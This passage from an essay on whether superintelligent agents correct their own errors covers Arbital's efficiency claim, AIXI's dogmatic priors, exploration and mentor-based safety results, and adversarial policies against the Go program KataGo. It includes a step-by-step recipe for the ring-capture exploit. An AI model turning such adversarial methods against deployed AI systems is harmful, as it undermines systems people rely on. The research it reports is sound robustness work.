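Petersen then argues that a coherent agent wants its future selves to share its goals. For software that can copy itself and exchange memories, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so what matters is that they continue the same purpose. The machine can also see that its designers directed it towards their goals, just as it directs its successors towards its own, so their intentions are relevant to what its goal is. It can guess why people want paperclips, which should lead it to make a sensible number of useful ones. Its designers in turn got their goals from other people, and Petersen thinks reconciling all these goals looks very much like ethical reasoning.

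The backward step is the doubtful one. An agent has a reason to keep its successors pursuing its current end, because that helps achieve it. It has no matching reason to defer to its predecessors, unless its end is still vague and its method of filling in the details gives their intentions some weight. Hibbard's smile recogniser was also a way for a machine to learn its end, and the machine could learn the wrong one and stick to it. Coherence alone doesn't seem to help much. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's remark that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering.

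Petersen gives a probability of about 30% to his conclusion that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also makes an exception for simple ends. If engineers defined a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, a machine built to make paperclips would have nothing left to learn about its end. The same is true of a machine whose end is defined by the number on a pleasure meter.

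## A superhuman Go program with a lasting blind spot

A machine can have an exactly defined end and still be wrong about how to reach it. Programs that play the board game Go are a good test of this, because their end is to win, which is clearly defined, and the best of them play far better than any human. They can show whether a player that strong still makes mistakes that people can see.

### The case for efficiency

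Arbital uses its comparison with share prices to support the idea that people can't foresee an efficient agent's mistakes. Suppose your uncle boasts that he can tell when General Motors shares are about to rise. You would be right to doubt him, because if anyone could reliably predict a 10% rise within a month, other traders would already have bought the shares and pushed the price up. Arbital recommends being at least as suspicious of anyone who claims to predict better than an efficient agent.

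The comparison with markets works less well for strategies because, as Arbital admits, a market sets prices and doesn't choose between plans. Nobody knows how to put up a hundred million dollars and have the market design a thorium reactor that no engineer could improve on. Arbital therefore relies more on the plausibility of the claim that a paperclip maximiser clever enough to worry about will not miss a better plan that a person can think of in five minutes. *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* pictures the maximiser as a time machine that looks up how many paperclips would follow from every possible action and takes the best one. This overstates what the agent can do, since a time machine could also look up the key to any cipher. The metaphor is meant to stop people imagining that they could win the agent over with an argument it had overlooked.

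All this assumes that the agent can consider a wide enough range of models and strategies. Arbital notes that an efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any human's and search at least as wide a space of strategies. A market gets its range from many traders who disagree and profit by correcting one another. A single agent has no internal equivalent of these traders unless someone builds one.

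The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that very few arguments about superintelligence need efficiency. Efficiency roughly means being smarter than people in every way, whereas the systems under discussion are usually smarter in some ways. He saw no reason to think that the safety problem or the economic value of AI changes in kind when the last human advantage disappears. The only change he saw at that point was in how hard it is for people to do anything useful. Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and has precedents in market prices and game-playing programs. He added that a program which isn't efficient at chess "must not even be able to play superhuman chess".

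That last claim is much stronger than anything Christiano was disputing, and people can test it. If it holds for board games in general, a program that plays superhuman Go should make no mistakes that people can predict.

### A proof in two premises

One reader of the Arbital page tried to prove that every superintelligence is efficient. The proof has two premises:

1. An AI is never knowingly biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
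2. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

Suppose that people could predict some error a superintelligence makes. The superintelligence could predict it too, by the second premise, and would already have corrected it, by the first. So a superintelligence makes no errors that people could predict.

The first premise is most likely to hold for simple estimates. An agent that learns it overstates the hydrogen in stars by 10% can divide its estimate by 1.1. Skills are harder to correct. Someone who learns that they are a poor judge of character needs to know which people they misjudge and how, because they can't just reverse all their judgements. The proof also doesn't cover strategies that never occurred to the agent, since it has no estimate of them to adjust.

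The second premise slides from being better overall to being better in every case. Let $A$ be the set of its own errors that the superintelligence can predict, and $H$ the set that people can predict. Being the better judge overall means something like

$$|A| > |H|,$$

but the proof needs

$$H \subseteq A,$$

which means that the superintelligence can predict every error that people can. Say that it makes 1,000 errors on a first pass, of which it can predict 990 and people can predict 20. It is obviously the better judge. But if even one of those 20 is among the 10 it missed, people can predict an error that it keeps.

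One could answer that predicting each error is a separate task, and that a superintelligence beats people at every task, however narrow. The proof then works, but only because the definition already rules out people seeing a mistake the machine has missed. A more interesting answer is that the machine could ask people what they think it has got wrong, or work out what they would say. This would help with many errors, but the machine would still have to pick the few correct complaints from the mistaken ones, and the better its record, the more sensible it looks to ignore complaints.

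### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group is alive, or permanently safe, if it surrounds two separate empty spaces that the opponent can't fill.

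AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, became the strongest Go program available to the public. It combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates who will win. The search looks ahead along likely continuations, applies the network to the positions it reaches, and chooses the move that then looks strongest. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before each move.

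KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The search corrects the network's initial estimates during a game, and training then builds those corrections into the network. With winning as its fixed objective, KataGo is about as close as any real program comes to the agent in the self-correction argument.

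KataGo's results in ordinary play are superb. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it in a three-game match with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He had asked for the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. In the first game KataGo played a strange second move that Shin later judged to be a mistake of about one point, but it ruined a month of his preparation, and he lost. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he won the next two games, the last by playing calmly for territory, but said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

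Shin said that KataGo's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect, because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. If he is right, this is a small error in means that a person can see. KataGo's search normally assumes an opponent who plays as KataGo would, so a gamble looks pointless, though it might be well worth trying against a tired human.

### A weak player that beats it

Researchers had found a much larger error four years earlier. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It had the same general design as KataGo, but it learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of games against itself. It had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, so its search could predict KataGo's replies.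 It began by playing at random against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained another adversary against the patched program.

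The new adversary exploited a different weakness, which remained even when KataGo searched more. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time at 4,096 visits a move, a level of search at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. In samples of 50 games, it won 82% when KataGo used a million visits a move and 72% when KataGo used ten million, which takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer. The adversary used 600 visits a move, and its training had taken about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

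The adversary is not a good Go player. Amateurs beat it easily. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. A forum post about the work, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, turns this into a recipe for human players:

- Make a small group inside KataGo's territory with just enough space to live.
- Let KataGo surround it, and quietly surround the stones that are doing the surrounding.
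- Fill in the ring's liberties one at a time. KataGo will often play elsewhere while this goes on.

For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring, when it is too late to save the stones.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick from records of the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, the team's record of these matches. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a lead that would let a professional beat anyone. He used the same idea to beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other people have beaten several more.

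KataGo therefore fails both halves of the test for efficiency at Go. People can predict the direction of its errors, since it rates these rings as much safer than they are. People can also think of a better strategy, because a beginner who has heard of the trick knows to defend the ring. Yudkowsky's claim about chess doesn't carry over to Go.

Some readers of the forum post denied that this was a human victory, since a machine had found the trick with a great deal of computation. The poster answered that chess players prepare with computers too, and nobody says that the computer won the game. The objection matters more to whether KataGo was efficient than to who won, because Arbital only claims that people can't see flaws in a modern chess program "without machine assistance". Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited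 the ring before. So KataGo may have been efficient relative to everyone in 2021, and stopped being so when researchers published a few games, although the network hadn't changed. An agent can therefore be efficient in this sense just because nobody has found its glaring errors yet.

### Why a ring looks safe

In the comments on that post, Wu gave an explanation for the mistake. KataGo then used a convolutional network, in which each point on the board can exchange information only with its neighbours at each step, so information from further away takes several steps to arrive. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

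This works for a group that branches like a tree, because the messages stop at the ends. In a ring, they can go round and come back, so a ring with six liberties might appear to have 12 or 18, and a group about to die would look safe. Wu supported this explanation by editing positions to break the ring while keeping the group inside surrounded, which made the misjudgement go away. He was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening, along with a shortage of examples. He guessed that large vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, which would put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated way of counting.

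Three of the four conditions for self-correction seem fairly well met here. The error loses games, so it is an error by the standard of KataGo's own end. Training changes the network in whatever direction predicts wins better, which serves as a motive. A partial fix was also easy, since KataGo's predictions shifted dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its practice games started from positions with rings. Detection failed because self-play tends to find the errors that KataGo can already exploit. Both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither tries to exploit one, and the mistake loses no games.

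More search helps, as the falling win rates show, but it doesn't fully make up for this, because the search relies on the network to pick out promising lines and evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as almost certainly safe, most of the extra visits go elsewhere. The paperclip agent had the same problem, since it was so confident its offcuts couldn't melt that it saw no point in testing the furnace.

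### Eighteen months of repairs

Since December 2022, Wu has included positions from the ring attack in KataGo's training. At first these made up only 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and it won 47% of its games with KataGo using 4,096 visits, still by attacking rings but in a slightly different way.

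Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They trained new attackers against each defence.

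| Defended program | Visits per move | Best ring attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so comparing the rows doesn't show which defences are stronger. But 65,536 visits is about a thousand times what KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level.

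The vision transformer made the same mistake without being a convolutional network, which counts against the simplest version of Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play instead, since a program playing a copy of itself has little reason to explore. Wu's point about the shortage of examples still stands, but it can't fully explain the mistake either, because the nine-round program saw plenty of rings. In each round, 18% of its games were against an adversary.

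The nine-round program reliably beat the attackers it had trained against, then lost to the next variation. The new attacks differ from the old ones in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. To a person, these differences are minor, and all the variations are about equally easy to defend against. The program seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule, which a teacher could explain to a novice in a minute.

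Another attacker found a mistake that doesn't involve rings. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo would naturally reply by capturing one stone back, but the attacker arranges the board so that the capture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules of Go forbid. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves that are illegal for this reason. Giving away the two stones would be a bad move even if the capture were legal.

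The defences did make the nine-round program much harder to attack from scratch. A new adversary beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack takes little compute compared with finding it, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Wang and colleagues had likewise thought it plausible that much more such training would eventually make KataGo require too much compute to exploit.

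In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers, and cut the estimated chance that a ring attack succeeds from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games, and every defence so far has looked good against existing attacks. In September 2026, according to KataGo's training site, training was going well with new transformer models. These are stronger players, and they may misjudge fewer rings. Given what happened to the earlier vision transformer, the change of network alone is not much reason to think that the problem is gone. Somebody would have to train a new attacker to find out.

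### Could a general agent find its own blind spots?

KataGo can't notice this weakness itself. Its network stays fixed while it plays, so losing to the same trick many times doesn't change its play or its confidence in the next game. A general agent could review its defeats, see that they all involve rings, and work on the weakness. It could also read Wang and colleagues' paper. So a defender of efficiency can fairly say that KataGo never satisfied the second premise of the reader's proof, because it can't predict its own errors. The Go results refute the claim that superhuman skill in a domain brings efficiency in that domain, but not the claim that a general superintelligence would be efficient.

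This defence is stronger. The adversary that found the ring did so by practising against a version of KataGo that didn't change. It had the same kind of network as KataGo and a seventh of the training, so finding the flaw didn't take a superior mind. A general agent could train adversaries against copies of itself and inspect its own network as it did so. It would also have other ways to fix what it found. For example, a short piece of ordinary code can count the liberties of any ring correctly, and the agent could check that count before trusting its network. Hard-coding has worked before, when the rule about passing completely stopped the first adversary.

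On the other hand, KataGo and its developers already look a bit like an agent that studies itself. The developers knew about the ring by the end of 2022, wanted to fix it, and had the games to study. A year and a half later, an attacker still won more than half of its games. This is evidence against the first premise of the proof, that an agent corrects any bias it knows about. It isn't conclusive, because the developers also cared about KataGo's strength in normal games and devoted only a small fraction of its training to rings. But the nine-round program devoted far more training to rings, and that didn't remove the bias either.

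An agent that studies itself also needs a reason to start looking for flaws. KataGo puts its chance of winning at 99%, and until someone used the trick, its excellent record supported that estimate. In 2021, an amateur's warning that its ring was in danger would have looked like any other amateur's misunderstanding of its moves. Searching for flaws without such a hint takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. An agent that wants to be safe has to do both repeatedly, for everything it might be wrong about, while an outsider needs to find only one attack that works.

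Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program keep learning while its opponents try to exploit it, which would be a first step towards testing the defence. A better test would give a general agent a strong program for a new game, since any recent language model may have been trained on text about the ring. The agent would have the computing power to study and retrain the program, but no hints about its weaknesses. When the agent had finished its repairs, researchers would train new attackers with steadily more computing power. If the attackers could not win until they had used about as much computing power as the program's training took, the agent would have protected its program better than KataGo's developers could protect KataGo. If they won with little computing power, using small variations on attacks that the agent had already fixed, then being able to study its own mistakes would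 not have been enough.

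## AIXI, an ideal agent that may never learn it is wrong

KataGo's blind spot might be due to its finite network and finite number of practice games. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent, AIXI, that has no such limits. It considers every world that a computer could simulate, learns from experience exactly as probability theory prescribes, and plans perfectly. Nobody can build it, because no computer could finish its calculations. If even AIXI can keep an error in its means forever, then thinking harder is not enough to remove all such errors.

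### How AIXI decides

AIXI interacts with its environment in rounds. In each round it chooses an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI's end is to collect as much reward as possible. This never changes, so it has a fixed objective. (*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the definition to many other ends.)

At the start, AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. An environment is a complete set of rules for how the world responds to actions, including when it gives a reward. AIXI initially assigns some probability to every computable environment, and more to simpler ones. These weights are the same as in the intelligence formula from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), so each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its probability.

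Legg and Hutter illustrate this preference with a question from intelligence tests. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. But the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives the same four numbers and then 58. If the program for the polynomial were 20 bits longer than the program for adding 2, AIXI would initially assign the polynomial about a millionth of the probability it assigns to adding 2.

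As observations and rewards come in, AIXI revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then compares all possible policies, a policy being a complete plan for what to do after any sequence of events, and follows the one with the highest expected reward:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h), \qquad w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\rho \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(h)}$$

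- $h$ is the history so far, meaning every past action, observation and reward.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all computable environments, and $\nu$ and $\rho$ stand for members of it.
- $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is the weight that $\nu$ has at the start.
- $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ would have produced the observations and rewards in $h$, given AIXI's actions.
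- $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the resulting probability that $\nu$ is the true environment.
- $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ is the future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in $\nu$. AIXI discounts this, so a reward $k$ rounds away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1.
- $\arg\max_\pi$ picks the policy with the highest total.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls AIXI Bayes-optimal with respect to its prior, the probabilities it initially assigns to possible environments. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent earns more reward on average when each environment is weighted by its prior probability, though AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment.

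Legg and Hutter describe a game in which AIXI's method works very well. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps both. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. Suppose AIXI starts 99% sure that the coins are fair and assigns the other 1% to both coins being biased, each landing heads nine times in ten. If two heads then come up ten times running, Bayes' rule raises that 1% to over 99.9%, and AIXI switches to guessing two.

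AIXI had a false belief and changed its plan as soon as the evidence showed it was wrong, just as the self-correction argument predicts. Correction was easier here because the player sees the coins whatever it guesses, whereas an agent often sees only the result of the action it chose.

### An option that looks too dangerous to try

A made-up example with round numbers shows how much difference this makes. An agent has two actions. The first pays 0.5 a round for ever. The second would in fact pay 1 a round for ever, but the agent gives this a probability of only 0.01. Otherwise it expects the second action to end all reward permanently, including the reward from the first. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 in every round is worth $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$, so the agent values its options as follows:

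$$\text{first: } 0.5 \times 100 = 50, \qquad \text{second: } 0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 0 = 1.$$

It takes the first action and receives 0.5. Both of its hypotheses about the second action predicted this reward, so the probability will still be 0.01 after a million rounds. Unlike the agent that was certain 51 is prime, which no evidence could have corrected, this agent would learn the truth from a single trial of the second action. But it never tries that action, so it forgoes half the reward it could have had.

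The agent avoids the trial because it expects the loss to be permanent. If a failed trial only cost it one round's reward, the second action would be worth

$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times (0.99 \times 50) = 50.005,$$

which is just above 50, so the agent would try it immediately. When failure is permanent, the agent needs to be more than 50% confident of success. Greater patience doesn't lower that figure, since it raises the value of both actions in the same proportion. More computing power doesn't help either, because the agent's arithmetic is already correct.

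### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can start with such a lopsided belief, even though its prior covers every computable environment and favours simple ones.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This hardly matters for pure prediction. A program written in one of these languages can run in any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter proved that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI, which has to act as well as predict.

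Leike and Hutter's main construction is a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, such as never doing anything. For that policy, they define an environment that behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect while AIXI does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once AIXI does anything. They call this going to hell. The new prior gives this environment a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments a weight of $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

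While AIXI does nothing, the two parts make identical predictions, so its experience never favours either, and the threat of hell keeps a probability of

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + \varepsilon/2} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, that is about 99%. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, AIXI expects doing anything at all to be worth less than 0.01. It therefore sits still as long as it expects more than 0.01 from sitting still, and acts only when its prospects are already close to the worst possible.

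Leike and Hutter also apply this to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If AIXI's dogma is a method that gets only every third bit right, it receives a third of the possible reward, and guessing by tossing a coin would do better. An AIXI that maximizes only the next round's reward does predict well, because it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

The dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, including the true one. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim, repeated in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), that AIXI eventually behaves optimally whenever its prior gives the true environment some probability. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy. It may stay wrong forever about the results of policies it doesn't follow.

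This also affects the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Because Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure $\Upsilon$ uses the same weights as AIXI's prior, AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition:

$$\max_{\pi} \Upsilon(\pi) = \Upsilon(\pi^{\text{AIXI}}).$$

But this holds only if the measure and the agent use the same language. Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, prove that for any version of the measure, some AIXI with a dogmatic prior scores as close as you like to the lowest possible score. One can also choose the measure so that an agent that does nothing forever earns almost the top score. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

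### Exploring until every error comes to light

The obvious repair is to make the agent try actions that it doesn't think are worth trying. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem of dogmatic priors and suggests adding a method of exploration such as Thompson sampling. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. In the example with two actions, it would pick the hopeful hypothesis about once in a hundred draws, so it would soon try the second action and double its income.

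But if the gloomy hypothesis had been true, the same agent would have lost everything just as quickly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general result of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider "asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected reward in any computable environment approaches the best they could still achieve from their current situation. Such an agent eventually corrects any error that keeps reducing its reward by a significant amount.

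Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability 1, an agent like this ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The result assumes that the agent's guarantee covers every computable environment, so the agent can't rule any out in advance. It also assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-perfect reward forever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption.

The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it presses a red button nine times and then never again. Some computable environment is exactly like the true one, except that the tenth press brings maximum reward for ever. The agent would have the same experience in both environments, so in the other one it would also stop at nine presses and miss that reward, and it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to any number of presses, so the agent can never stop pressing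 the button for good.

If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 presses is about 0.7% ($0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$), and that chance falls towards zero as the presses continue. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every such opportunity without losing most of its other abilities. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time, which include the Thompson sampler.

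Even the guarantee is less attractive than it sounds. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit counts as optimal, because it is doing as well as any agent could from there.

Much research on agents that learn from reward avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can undo any mistake. People can't assume this. Cohen and colleagues write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and wasn't reckless enough to test it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal.

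The theorem implies that no agent can be guaranteed both to find every serious error in every possible world and to stay safe in a dangerous one. It doesn't show that curiosity is always fatal, because it doesn't specify how long the agent will last and doesn't apply to agents with weaker guarantees. In terms of the four conditions, an agent can always detect the error by trying the alternative, but the trial may do more harm than the correction would do good.

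### Would a reasonable prior help?

A defender of self-correction can reply that dogmatic priors are contrived, and that a superintelligence would start from a more sensible one. Leike and Hutter agree that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but it is difficult to say what a natural one would be. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank programming languages by how easily they can imitate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

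Another idea, requiring a language that translates easily into and out of some standard one, would not rule out dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's figures, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for the standard one. The extra bits needed in the other direction mainly describe the standard machine and the dogma, and a dogma such as "do nothing" is very short. Somebody would also have to choose the standard language.

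Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, note that theorists often treat the choice of language as irrelevant in the limit, but they accept that it may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate version of the ideal predictor on it. This seems sensible, because a system trained on what people have written would start with a good idea of which actions are fatal and which only look alarming. But it would know much less about actions that nobody has taken, and it might well inherit people's mistakes about them.

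Ordinary priors also leave some errors uncorrected. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action's rewards will never start, and it spreads the other 50% over all possible starting rounds, with earlier ones more likely. Its discount factor is 0.9.

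A trial is worthwhile at the beginning, because trying the second action once and then acting on the result is worth about 0.59 a round, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the payments will never start, and from then on no trial is worth the reward it would give up. If the payments start in round 150, it will never find out. The agent faces no threat of hell in this example, and its prior isn't strange. Cohen and colleagues think it's reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring like this, given what happens to agents that never stop.

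Leike and Hutter mention an important exception. If every mistake can be undone and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible one in a standard class of environments.

### Learning without trying it yourself

AIXI can learn about an action it has never taken, just as most people know that bleach is poisonous without having drunk any. This is because each of its hypotheses describes a whole world, so evidence about one part of the world can count for or against what a hypothesis implies about another.

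Suppose someone tells the agent with two actions that the second one is safe. To change its mind, the agent has to raise its probability that this is true from 1% to more than 50%. It will do so if it thinks the person is more than 99 times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false. A good instruction manual could meet that standard. But no manual can help an agent with a dogmatic prior, because the environment with hell in it copies everything else the agent would see, including all the manuals and honest advice.

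The agent could also watch somebody else take the risk. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose its action, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn from the mentor. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of letting the mentor choose falls to zero.

They tested a simplified Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid containing traps that deducted 30 points a round for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of its moves. On average over 20 runs, it outperformed the mentor and three agents, including a Thompson sampler, that explored on their own until they fell into traps. The test favoured Mentee, since real mentors seldom know where every trap is.

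A mentor who took the second action even once would correct the agent's error in the made-up example. If the mentor also feared that action, the error would remain. Cohen and colleagues admit that Mentee could still destroy itself while following its own judgement, if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops this approach with a design related to AIXI that deliberately uses something like the fear of hell. The agent considers every conceivable environment possible, so it can't rule out that an event that has never happened before will bring the lowest possible reward from then on. This gives it a reason to be careful with anything new. The number of rounds it spends exploring under a mentor grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds, so a run a thousand times as long needs only a little over a hundred times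 as much exploration. It consults the mentor for safety in only a fixed number of further rounds, however long the run.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent ask for help whenever its situation is unfamiliar. It treats the chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of the chances at each step, so even an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand steps.

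Mentors may not be available, so Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent whose only precaution is to decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. This works if the situations keep coming from the same source, so that new ones mostly resemble old ones. But Plaut proves that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are beneficial. A superintelligence doing things nobody has done before might often be in that position, and no mentor would have the relevant experience either.

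### Is the cautious agent making a mistake?

One could also deny that AIXI has made any error. Legg and Hutter describe a game that supports this. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?". If you answer "Yes", he gives you the note. If you answer "No", he keeps it. By the 13th note you have worked out that "Yes" is the better answer, but you don't know that he will shoot you if you say it this time. Legg and Hutter hold that "Yes" is still the most intelligent answer, given what you know, although it isn't the most successful one. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might do better by answering "No".

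By the same reasoning, the agent that never tries the second action is choosing correctly, because given its beliefs, 50 is better than 1. But false beliefs are errors in means too, and this agent is 99% confident of a disaster that wouldn't happen. Unlike the player at the table, who had twelve rounds of evidence, an agent with a dogmatic prior has no evidence for its dogma. It isn't just unlucky either, because the belief makes it do worse in every round forever, not just once.

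A person who knows that the second action gives a reward of 1 can easily think of a better strategy than the agent's. So even with unlimited computing power, the agent isn't instrumentally efficient relative to that person.

People usually use the self-correction argument to predict that a superintelligence will find whatever route actually leads to its end. For that prediction to hold, the agent must correct its false beliefs as well as choose well given the beliefs it has. AIXI always chooses well given its beliefs, but with the wrong prior it would do nothing forever.

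## Agents that pursue the means as if it were the end

AIXI pursues the right end no matter how bad its prior is. It collects too little reward because of a false belief, which better information would sometimes correct. Other agents stick to a bad sub-goal even when they have all the information they need.

An agent can come to pursue a means as if it were the end in two ways. It may divide its task into parts and do each part perfectly, but get a poor result because the parts fit together badly. It still has its original end, so the poor result is a mistake by its own standard. Or a designer may reward the agent for reaching a means, and reaching it then becomes the agent's end. The two can look alike from outside, since in both the agent keeps doing something that no longer helps. But the self-correction argument applies only to the badly divided task.

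### Two doors

Both problems are familiar in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Programmers often split a long task into sub-tasks, which the program learns separately and then combines. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, describes a robot that starts in one room and has to reach a goal in the next, losing a point for every move. Its two sub-tasks are to leave the first room and then to go to the goal from wherever it comes out.

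Suppose the first room has two doors. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal. The far door is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. If the sub-task is to leave the room by the shortest path, the robot takes the near door and needs 13 steps in all, although it could have reached the goal in 9.

Dietterich calls a policy *recursively optimal* if the policy for each sub-task is the best by that sub-task's own standard, given the policies for the sub-tasks below it. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most reward of any policy that the division into sub-tasks allows. The 13-step route is recursively optimal, but only the 9-step route is hierarchically optimal. A hierarchically optimal policy may still not be the best possible policy, because the division can rule out the best one, for example by forbidding some action during a sub-task.

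More skill at leaving the room doesn't help, because the robot already leaves it perfectly. A clumsier robot that took the wrong door half the time would do better, averaging 11 steps.

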